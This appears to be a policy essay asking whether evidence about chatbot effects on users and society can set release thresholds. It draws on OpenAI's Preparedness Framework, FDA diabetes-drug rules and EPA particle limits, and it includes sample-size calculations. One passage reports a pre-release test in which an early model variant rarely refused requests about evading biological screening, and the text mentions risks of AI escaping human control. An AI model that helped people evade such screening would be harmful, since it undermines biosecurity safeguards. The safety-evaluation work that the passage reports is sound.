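# Can evidence about user effects and societal impact support go/no-go release thresholds for AI?

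## Release thresholds and the three layers of safety evidence

A release threshold is a rule, set in advance, that a particular measured result will block, delay, restrict or reverse the release of an AI system. Since 2023, companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted such rules for a few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. These dangers arise from capabilities that a developer can test for before any outsider has used the model.

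Other harms depend much more on who uses a system and how. A chatbot may leave some users more confident in false beliefs, or reliant on it for company. Large volumes of synthetic text may weaken trust in shared sources of news. It is an open question whether evidence about such effects can support release decisions as firm as those companies already base on capability tests. Answering it requires first establishing how firm those existing decisions are.

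### The High biological threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas that meet its five criteria (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines High and Critical capability levels for each.

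A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is counterfactual if it lets the novice do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

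Because 2021 predates ChatGPT and its competitors, OpenAI cannot classify a model below High on the ground that other chatbots already offer the same help. The alternative would be to look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. OpenAI has left some room for that elsewhere in the framework. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such an adjustment would change the requirements that follow from a model's classification, but not the classification itself.

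OpenAI's tests measure something narrower than the thresholds it defines. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and benchmarks on troubleshooting experiments and virology work. The model completes these tasks without a novice taking part, so they are proxy measures, which are easy to take and stand in for the harm of interest. Somebody still has to judge what score amounts to meaningful help for a person in a lab. An internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

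When a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to the public. At the Critical level, OpenAI's stated response is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Neither rule is a permanent ban. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High in biology and chemistry and as Critical in cybersecurity, and launched both on 17 November 2026.

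Once a model is in the High category, attention shifts from its ability to the strength of its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example of this work. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, received access three weeks before launch. It found that an early variant without OpenAI's separate filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

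OpenAI has also acted on these thresholds without proof that a model had crossed them. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and a terminal, says the company treated the product as High in biology and activated the safeguards although it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI did this again in August 2026, with more disruption to its own work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that early tests of Astra, then unreleased, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for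 deployment, and a hold on its largest planned training run of that type. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the Astra result and to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. Later that month it still released the model, with added safeguards, as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) called the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

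All these decisions were made under the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which replaced the December 2023 original. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fit the systems it was building, and OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from two weeks after that announcement, still links to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, follows the same tracked areas and High and Critical levels.

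How much the framework binds OpenAI is disputed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits version 2 with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't set a level of assurance that safeguards must reach. That reading seems right, since OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own leadership decides what is sufficient. Still, the Astra episode shows that a rule with this much discretion can stop expensive work.

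### Capability, risk and compute

The High biological threshold is a capability threshold, which means it depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this type of rule with two others.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on stricter duties. This number is convenient because developers can forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

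A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. An AI threshold might require that the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, with neither label applying in between.

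Koessler and colleagues think the risk threshold is the ideal rule in theory, because people care about harm and capability is only a proxy for it. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk it happens to face. But the risks are hard to estimate. Nobody has records for AI-assisted bioterrorism comparable to the component failure rates and long service records that aircraft engineers use. Koessler and colleagues describe current AI risk estimates as "still highly unreliable", and add that a company required to stay under a number has an incentive to produce a low one. Setting a threshold also requires value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

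They advise using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk of a given kind is too much. It would then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, which triggers day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold should be only one of several inputs to that capability threshold. Risk estimates may also inform release decisions directly, without settling them, and could carry more weight if they become more reliable.

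OpenAI's biological threshold has part of this structure. The framework describes both the capability and the risk for which it is a proxy, a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state actors. It gives no figure for how large an increase would be too large.

Koessler and colleagues confine their argument to public safety and security, though they say their tools can probably be applied to many other societal harms. For effects on users, risk thresholds may well be more suitable than capability thresholds. A frequent harm is easier to count than one that has never happened, and a company with a very large user base could in principle estimate how often its product makes a problem worse. A distinct dangerous capability can be hard to find. For example, a model uses the same skill at warm, attentive conversation whether the user is comforted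 or becomes dependent. A developer could hardly treat that skill as the hazard, so a rule about emotional reliance would probably have to refer to the rate and severity of the outcome. The rule would then depend on the quality of the estimate, which is the main weakness of risk thresholds.

### From capability to society

The second idea behind the question comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that divides safety evaluation into three layers, each of which adds context: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The paper draws its argument for these layers from the history of safety engineering. Early safety engineers, who worked with hazardous materials in constrained settings, examined each component for ways it could fail and treated the sum of those checks as an assessment of the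 whole. That approach fails when software and people interact freely, because harm can arise from the interaction even when no single part has failed. The paper argues that testing an AI model in isolation repeats this mistake.

Misinformation is their worked example. At the capability layer, an evaluator tests whether a system is likely to produce false statements. A high error rate is a warning, but it doesn't show whether people believe the errors. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator has to study people using the system, because belief depends on who they are, the setting, and product features such as clear labels on synthetic content. The systemic layer concerns public knowledge and trust in shared media. These depend on what people expect of information they come across in public and whether institutions check facts and provide authoritative accounts, both of which lie well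 outside the product. The same model with the same error rate could therefore do far more damage in a country without trusted fact-checkers than in one with them.

The second layer, interaction-level evidence, is about what happens to people when they use a system, such as changed beliefs and emotional reliance. The third layer, systemic evidence, is about institutions, markets or public knowledge.

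Weidinger and colleagues stress that the boundaries between the layers are gradual. Attacking a system to see what it will produce measures capability, but the difficulty of the attack also shows how hard it would be for a malicious user to misuse the system. If a system works worse for some groups of users, it may later have unequal effects across society. OpenAI defines its High biological threshold by what a novice could achieve with the model's help, which is a claim about human interaction, but uses tests from the capability layer to decide whether a model has reached it. Capability thresholds therefore already include an inference from what a model can do to what a person would do with it.

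Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance, and they expect evaluators to work on all three at once. For a release decision, however, the layers differ in when their evidence becomes available. A developer can finish capability tests before anyone outside has access, and it can also run trials with volunteers before launch if it is willing to wait for them. Effects on public trust or on a labour market can hardly appear until many people use the system, so direct systemic evidence will usually come too late to stop a first release. It will instead inform decisions about whether to restrict or withdraw a product already in use, or whether to release its successor.

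Measurement at any layer also does not settle whether to release a system. An evaluator chooses a target, turns it into something observable, measures it, and must then compare the result with a standard of what is "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues insist that neither the choice of target nor this comparison is ever neutral. They conclude that evaluations must have real consequences, with legitimate institutions behind the thresholds and developers able to delay, stop or suspend a deployment. Koessler and colleagues similarly see regulators as the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. At present companies mostly set the thresholds themselves, although the law has begun to shape what they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation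 alongside those for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. The company's Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation, which is an effect on people.

### Three strengths of support

Whether evidence about users and society can "support" a release threshold depends on how much the word has to carry.

The strongest role for this evidence would be to support a red line, a threshold meant to be binding. If a trial or monitoring programme produced a certain result, the developer would withhold or withdraw the system, however useful it was. The evidence would therefore have to withstand determined challenges from people who stand to lose a great deal from the decision.

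A weaker use of the evidence is to trigger review or safeguards. The developer must then do something specific, such as run a larger study, add protections for a vulnerable group or hold back a feature until an independent reviewer has looked at it, and the release can go ahead once that is done. Errors are less serious here because a false alarm causes delay and expense, whereas under a red line it would keep the product off the market.

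In the weakest role, decision-makers weigh the evidence against benefits, costs and competing evidence, and no particular result commits them to anything. Koessler and colleagues would currently give estimates of AI risk roughly this role.

On this scale, the High biological threshold, the standard example of a firm rule, is a trigger for safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to a red line because it requires a halt to development, but the halt lasts only until adequate safeguards exist, and Astra was broadly released within weeks of its Critical rating. The capability tests that companies rely on therefore do not support an absolute prohibition, and it would be unfair to reject evidence about users and society for the same limitation. That evidence should instead be judged by whether it can fill the middle role. Each kind of evidence can do so if a developer or regulator could name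 a result in advance, measure it reliably enough, and defend being bound to act on it by holding back a new model, restricting it, or withdrawing one that people already use.

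## What a threshold requires of uncertain evidence, with examples from medicines and air pollution

Evidence about how an AI system affects its users or society is almost always statistical. A study might estimate that a new chatbot makes 10% more people emotionally reliant on it, with a margin of error that includes no increase. Even so, regulators of medicines and air pollution have made binding decisions on statistical evidence for decades. Their experience and some simple arithmetic give a fairly clear idea of what a release threshold would require of such evidence.

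### Five requirements

Suppose a company plans to replace a chatbot with a new version, and worries that more users will become emotionally reliant on it. To commit to a release threshold, the company needs a measure fixed in advance, a cut-off, results in time for the decision, a way to attribute the effect to this release, and stated rates of false alarm and missed harm.

Fixing the measure means deciding who counts as reliant, which users to study and for how long. A company that makes these choices after seeing the data can pick the ones that favor the answer it wants. An analyst who compares two identical chatbots on twenty unrelated outcomes, testing each at the usual 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. Critics could cite that difference to block a harmless release, and a company keen to launch could report only the outcome on which its product looks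 best.

The cut-off, the value at which the decision changes, has to account for uncertainty as well as the size of the effect. "No more than a 20% rise in reliance" could mean that the best estimate must be below 20%, or that the whole margin of error must be. A small study with a best estimate below 20% would pass the first test but could easily fail the second.

Results must also arrive before the decision is made. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a study with two years of follow-up would probably produce results when the model it studied was long gone. Slow evidence is still useful for rules about features that persist across versions, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations.

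Attribution means showing that the release caused the effect. Users' reliance on a chatbot might rise in the month after a launch because it is winter, because the product has attracted lonelier users, or because a competitor has closed its companion app. The best way to rule out such explanations is to randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare them over the same weeks. The company also has to choose a baseline, since a version that seems no more harmful than its predecessor may still seem harmful compared with using no chatbot. A developer interested in marginal risk would want to compare it with the rival products people would otherwise use.

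Every threshold also produces two kinds of error: false alarms, which block harmless releases, and missed harms, which let harmful ones through. A stricter threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed harms. Only better or more data can reduce both. If the company states the two error rates in advance, outsiders can see how much risk it has chosen to take and who will bear it.

Existing capability tests do not meet all of these requirements either. OpenAI's biology tests do well on timing and attribution, but they involve no novices, so estimates of how often they raise false alarms or miss harms depend largely on judgement.

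### Rare harms need very large studies

Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 in every 10,000 users of the current version show signs of serious reliance in a given month, and that the new version would raise this to 18. With 100 million users, that would be 30,000 more people, which is surely enough to matter.

To find out, the company assigns users at random to the two versions. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power), which leaves a 20% rate of missed harm. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group, n, is:

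n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0015 and 0.0018. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 287,000 people per group, or 574,000 in all. To miss a rise of this size only 5% of the time, the company would need about 476,000 per group.

The sample is so large because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. Larger effects and more common outcomes need far fewer people:

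| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 | about 287,000 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 | about 16,000 |
| 15 in 100 | 18 in 100 | about 2,400 |

A company is unlikely to recruit 574,000 volunteers for a trial before launch, but if its product already has 100 million users, it could run a comparison that large on less than 1% of them. This would expose 287,000 people to the new version before anyone knew whether it was harmful. The company would also have to identify the reliant users among more than half a million people, presumably by automated scoring, and scoring errors would make the difference between the two groups harder to detect.

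The company could also measure a more common outcome. If 15 in 100 users show mild signs of reliance, a trial with 2,400 people per group could detect a rise to 18 in 100. Mild reliance would then be a proxy for serious reliance, and the company would need some reason to think that the two rise together.

Small studies that find no cases of a harm are especially easy to misread. If the true rate of the harm is p, the chance that none of the n people in a study experience it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A study of 1,000 people with no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000, which is twice the old version's rate in the example. Such a study has a 22% chance of finding no cases if the true rate is 15 in 10,000, and a 17% chance if it is 18 in 10,000, so finding none barely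 helps distinguish the two rates. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 people, none of them affected.

### How likely harm must be to justify a block

Even a good study leaves some doubt about whether the new version is harmful. How much doubt the company should tolerate depends on how bad it would be to release a harmful version or to hold back a harmless one.

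Let H be the cost of releasing a harmful model, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is harmful. Releasing it costs pH on average, because the harm occurs only if the model is harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B on average, because the company loses something of value only if the model is harmless. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, and rearranging gives:

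Block when p > B ÷ (B + H)

If releasing a harmful model is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should block above 50%. A company that blocks only when it is 95% sure of harm is behaving as if blocking a harmless model were 19 times as bad as releasing a harmful one. Some products may well be valuable enough to justify that standard, but the company should have to make that case openly.

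The 5% significance level limits how often a study reports a difference when none exists. It doesn't depend on the stakes or on how plausible the harm was beforehand, so it can't replace this calculation. A result that isn't statistically significant can easily leave the probability of harm above 10%.

Even weak evidence can be enough for a threshold. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 chatbot updates are harmful, and a cheap study flags half of the harmful updates and a fifth of the harmless ones. That makes 50 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so a flagged update has a 22% chance of being harmful, compared with 6.5% for an unflagged one.

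If H is nine times B, the company should block every update that triggers a warning, although almost four in five of those blocks will be mistakes. Without the study, blocking every update and releasing every update would lead to the same loss, 900 times B per 1,000 updates. With the study, the loss falls to 630 times B, of which 180 comes from false alarms and 450 from the 50 harmful updates it misses. If H equals B, the company should ignore the same warning, because a 22% chance of harm is well below the 50% threshold. The study is worth running only where its result could move the probability of harm across the threshold.

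The same reasoning supports milder responses, such as a month's delay and a larger study, on weaker evidence. They lower B, so a much smaller probability of harm can justify them. If the company can withdraw a model quickly, harm accumulates only until the withdrawal. This lowers H and raises the probability of harm needed to justify a block.

The rule treats harm as something a model either causes or doesn't, but most effects on users are matters of degree. It also depends on B and H, which have to be estimated. For a chatbot, B includes the company's revenue and the comfort, learning and convenience that users would miss, and people will disagree about how to weigh these against distress in a small minority. The company bears much of B, whereas its users bear most of H. If the company sets the ratio alone, it will tend to choose one that favours release, which is a good reason for somebody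 else to have a say.

### Diabetes drugs: ruling out harm in two steps

Medicines regulators face the same two errors, and in one rule they set numerical limits on how much doubt they would accept. Before December 2008, a company seeking to sell a new type 2 diabetes drug in the United States had only to show that the drug lowered blood sugar (American Medical News, 2009). Blood sugar is a proxy measure. Lowering it should reduce damage to small blood vessels, but cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes. A drug could in principle lower blood sugar and still harm the heart.

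The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked drug companies for direct evidence. Its guidance document *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set out how to compare serious cardiovascular events in patients taking a new drug with those in a control group. The comparison gives a risk ratio, which is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means a 30% higher rate on the drug. Because any trial gives only an estimate of this ratio, the company also calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The FDA based its limits on the upper end of that range.

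Before applying for approval, the company was expected to show that the upper end was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company generally had to run another trial after launch to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another trial.

Because FDA used the upper end of the interval, uncertainty counted against the company. Suppose two drugs each show a risk ratio of 1.1. If one company's trials recorded 50 cardiovascular events in total, the upper end would be about 1.9 and the drug would fail. If the other company's trials recorded 1,000, the upper end would be about 1.25 and the drug would pass both limits. An ordinary test for harm would have cleared both drugs, since neither ratio differs significantly from 1. A company can protect itself under such a test by running small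 trials, which rarely show significant harm, but small trials make FDA's limits harder to meet. OpenAI similarly paused over Astra because of a capability it could not rule out.

The two limits also helped with timing. By a standard approximation, the number of events a company needs is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the limit. If a drug has no effect on the heart, the company needs about 91 events for an 80% chance of getting below 1.8, and about 456 for the same chance of getting below 1.3. A useful drug could therefore reach patients after about a fifth of the events, while the company went on collecting the rest. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in other industries, which use two risk thresholds. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold. If the risk is between the two, the operator has to keep reducing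 it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

FDA also specified how companies should collect the evidence. An independent committee should judge each suspected heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Companies should write down in advance how they planned to pool their trials. They should include older and sicker patients, because these patients would take the drug in practice and would have enough cardiovascular events to make the estimate meaningful. FDA expected that trials would have to last longer than the typical three to six months, and gave two years as an example of a minimum.

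FDA also did not intend the limits to work mechanically. It warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end stayed below 1.8. The guidance was formally a recommendation, and companies could propose other approaches, but a 2007 law allowed FDA to require the trial after launch.

The results were better than FDA had feared. By March 2020, when FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) replaced the 2008 guidance with a new draft, none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a reduced risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, noted that FDA had approved drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes.

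The draft replaces the two limits with minimum amounts of patient exposure to the drug. Companies should gather at least 4,000 patient-years in their late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease. FDA can still ask for data on enough events to rule out a meaningful risk if a particular drug raises concern. An advisory committee had told the agency in 2018 that such demands should be based on signals of risk, not a "one-size-fits-all approach".

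The 2008 rule seems to have been useful, even though it was expensive and the harm it guarded against did not turn up. The trials settled a serious question about drugs that people take for years, and they revealed benefits that studies of blood sugar alone would have missed. The episode also suggests that a threshold adopted on suspicion of harm should have a review date, so that it can be relaxed if the results are good.

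Much of this could work for AI. A panel could judge transcripts for signs of serious reliance without knowing which version of a chatbot produced them. A developer could also aim to rule out a large increase in risk first and a smaller one later. At the invented rate of 15 in 10,000, about 61,000 people in two equal groups would be enough to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 304,000 would be enough to rule out 1.3. Among users with ten times that rate, perhaps people with a history of mental illness, roughly 6,100 would be enough to rule out 1.8.

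Chatbots also differ greatly from medicines. A diabetes drug stays the same molecule throughout a two-year trial, but a developer may change a chatbot several times in that period, and each change raises the question of whether the old results still apply. Emotional reliance also lacks a definition as widely agreed as that of a heart attack, which a blinded committee can confirm from medical records, and a user might call friendship some of what a researcher might count as reliance. Control groups are hard to maintain too, because people assigned to go without a chatbot, or to keep an old one, can open a rival product on their phones.

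FDA could also refuse to let a company sell its drug, and drug companies followed the statistical method because they needed FDA's permission. The method would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but a general-purpose chatbot needs no comparable approval in the United States, so a developer that finds such trials too slow or too expensive can launch without them.

### Fine particles: a limit with no safe level

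Evidence about air pollution is further from the ideal experiment, because nobody can randomly assign cities to decades of dirty air. There is also no particular concentration at which the air becomes dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless sets a legal limit for fine particles (PM2.5), which are up to about 2.5 micrometres across.

EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over three years. The evidence came largely from population studies, which compare rates of death and illness among people who breathe different amounts of pollution. These comparisons can mislead because people in polluted areas may also be poorer, or sicker for other reasons. EPA relied on newer studies that accounted better for these differences,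 and on experiments with animals and human volunteers that showed how particles could damage the body. It concluded that exposure to fine particles causes deaths and cardiovascular disease.

That conclusion still did not determine a numerical limit. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that particulate matter causes "a continuum of adverse health effects at any airborne concentration greater than zero". The Clean Air Act requires a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and it leaves the level to the EPA Administrator's judgement.

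Two Administrators used that judgement very differently, as the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) recounts. In 2020 the Administrator stressed the uncertainties in the population studies. He took the mean of the average pollution levels in the main studies, which was 13.5 micrograms. Since that was above the existing limit of 12, he left the limit alone. His successor, who had newer studies, used the lowest average in any key US study, 9.3 micrograms. He set the limit just below it, so that even people in the most polluted places would breathe cleaner air than the people in whom researchers had most confidently found harm. By the time of the 2024 decision, all of EPA's scientific advisers wanted a limit below 12, but a majority recommended 8 to 10 micrograms and a minority 10 to 11.

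Industry groups and several states challenged the new limit in court. In November 2025 EPA, under another new Administrator, asked the court to strike the limit down. The D.C. Circuit unanimously refused on 26 June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). It accepted that the evidence might also have supported other numbers. It upheld the limit because Congress had given the decision to the Administrator, and the Administrator who set the limit had considered the relevant studies and explained how he got from them to 9.

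The limit remained in place in November 2026, but its future was uncertain. Business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). EPA had also missed the legal deadline of February 2026 for identifying the areas that break the limit. *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* (Jones, 2026) reported that a federal judge had given the agency until 6 February 2027.

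The most useful lesson for AI is how to set a limit when there is no safe level. Reliance on chatbots and loss of trust in news probably have no natural boundary between harmless and harmful either, so any cut-off will look somewhat arbitrary. EPA tied its limit to the lowest exposure at which good studies had found harm, and gave its reasons. A developer or regulator could do the same. But the court deferred to EPA because a statute had assigned it the decision, and a company that chose its own limit could not expect the same deference from its critics.

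Unusually, under the Supreme Court's 2001 decision, EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets the limit, although it can take account of practical difficulties when it enforces it. In terms of the earlier formula, Congress removed B from the decision about where to set the limit. Treating B as zero would mean blocking anything with the slightest chance of harm, and for a pollutant with no safe level it would mean demanding perfectly clean air. EPA avoids that by judging how much protection is adequate, so even a rule that excludes cost, which is about as close to a red line as regulators come, includes a judgement about how much harm to accept.

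The precedent is weaker on attribution because the limit applies to the air over an area, whoever polluted it. If an area exceeds the limit, the state has to plan reductions, and the breach affects the permits that industry needs there. EPA does not have to show which factory caused which death. A comparable rule for AI would limit some effect across a population and tighten the conditions on every developer once the country exceeded that limit. This could be a sensible way to handle harms that many products cause together, but regulators could not use it to decide whether one company should release one model.

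It would also be slow. EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit, and its deadline for naming the areas that violate it is more than five and a half years later. That pace is tolerable for a pollutant whose chemistry and health effects change little in the meantime, and which is measured in the same units by monitors around the country. EPA sets limits of this kind for only six common pollutants, each with its own body of scientific evidence. There is no agreed list of AI's effects on users and society.

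## Which harms a threshold can cover: the objection that the scope has no limit

The lack of an agreed list of effects is the basis of an objection to setting release thresholds for AI's impact on users and society at all. The argument has four steps:

1. A release threshold needs a closed list of harms, because a developer cannot choose a measure or a cut-off for a harm it hasn't named.
2. AI's effects on users and society form an open list. The six harm areas that Weidinger and colleagues identify already run from toxic content to environmental damage, and new products bring new effects.
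3. A developer that tests for everything on an open list will find that every release fails on something.
4. A developer that tests for only part of the list chooses what to look at, and can leave out whatever would hold up its product.

If all four steps hold, such a threshold would block either every release or only the releases the developer was willing to block anyway.

Criticism of the EU's AI Act gives some support to the claim that the list of harms is open-ended. The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". According to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the term covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or to "the society as a whole", if that harm can spread at scale. The last item could cover almost anything. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* describes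 the definition as vague and open to two interpretations, with problems over where a risk must originate and how far it must affect the EU's market. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for invoking systemic risk "as if it were already a stable regulatory concept" when specialists still dispute what it means.

However, the vagueness of one legal term does not show that a usable list is impossible. The air contains many harmful substances, yet the EPA sets national air quality limits for only six. Dangerous capabilities are open-ended too. A capable model might help with fraud, stalking or poisoning, yet OpenAI tracks only three areas. If an open set of harms made thresholds impossible, it would rule out the capability thresholds that companies already use. The developer or regulator needs a defensible way to decide which harms to include, but the list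 doesn't have to be complete.

### How a longer list affects false alarms

Testing for more harms produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 50 independent tests at the 5% significance level, a harmless release has a 92% chance of failing at least one.

The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Stricter tests need more participants. In the earlier example, a trial needed about 2,400 people per group to detect a rise in mild reliance from 15 to 18 in 100. If reliance were one of 20 harms on the list, the same trial would need about 4,600 per group, which is less than twice as many.

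This correction deals only with chance. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably does make something slightly worse for somebody, and a developer with enough data would find it, so the cut-off for each harm has to be above zero. EPA faced the same difficulty with fine particles, which have no known safe level, and set a limit anyway. A release should fail only if it causes a harm larger than the cut-off chosen beforehand. A long list of harms then takes more work, because each needs its own measure and study, but it doesn't make every release fail.

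### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI closed its own list in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced five criteria for choosing which capabilities the company should prepare for in advance. A risk has to meet all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
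- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of actor, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

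OpenAI does not apply these criteria one by one to emotional reliance, political persuasion or job loss. On a plain reading of the definitions, the results would look roughly like this:

| Criterion | Emotional reliance | Political persuasion | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, through isolation or a worsened mental health crisis | Yes, for example through incitement to violence | Yes |
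| Measurable | No, because no distinct capability tracks the harm | Partly: trials can measure changed opinions, but not their political consequences | Partly: tests of work tasks don't show whether employers will cut jobs |
| Severe | Only if deaths across many users count together | Not if the harm is an unfair election | Yes, if lost wages count as damage |
| Net new | Yes, at sufficient scale | Yes, if personalised persuasion becomes much cheaper | Yes, at sufficient scale |
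| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no | Disputed | No |

Each harm fails mainly on a different criterion. Emotional reliance fails mainly on measurability, because a test of conversational skill can't distinguish comfort from dependence. A trial could measure reliance in users, but OpenAI's criterion requires a test of capability.

Harm from emotional reliance could also be severe without looking like a catastrophe. To use invented figures, if a chatbot with a billion users caused two additional deaths per million users each year, the total would be 2,000 deaths a year. That falls within OpenAI's "thousands", but the public would hear about each death separately. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether to add such deaths together.

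Job loss easily reaches the financial bar. If five million workers each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $250 billion a year. Some of that money would return as lower prices or higher profits, so economists could disagree about how much of it is damage. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes job loss more clearly. Jobs usually disappear over months or years, and governments can respond with unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes. They may respond badly, but under this criterion harm is remediable as long as feasible remedies exist.

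The obstacle to a threshold for political persuasion is the framework's definition of severity, which counts deaths, injuries and financial losses. A model that helped someone steal an election without bloodshed or economic collapse would not meet that definition, even if the evidence were certain. Better measurement couldn't settle whether such a loss should count, because that is a value judgement.

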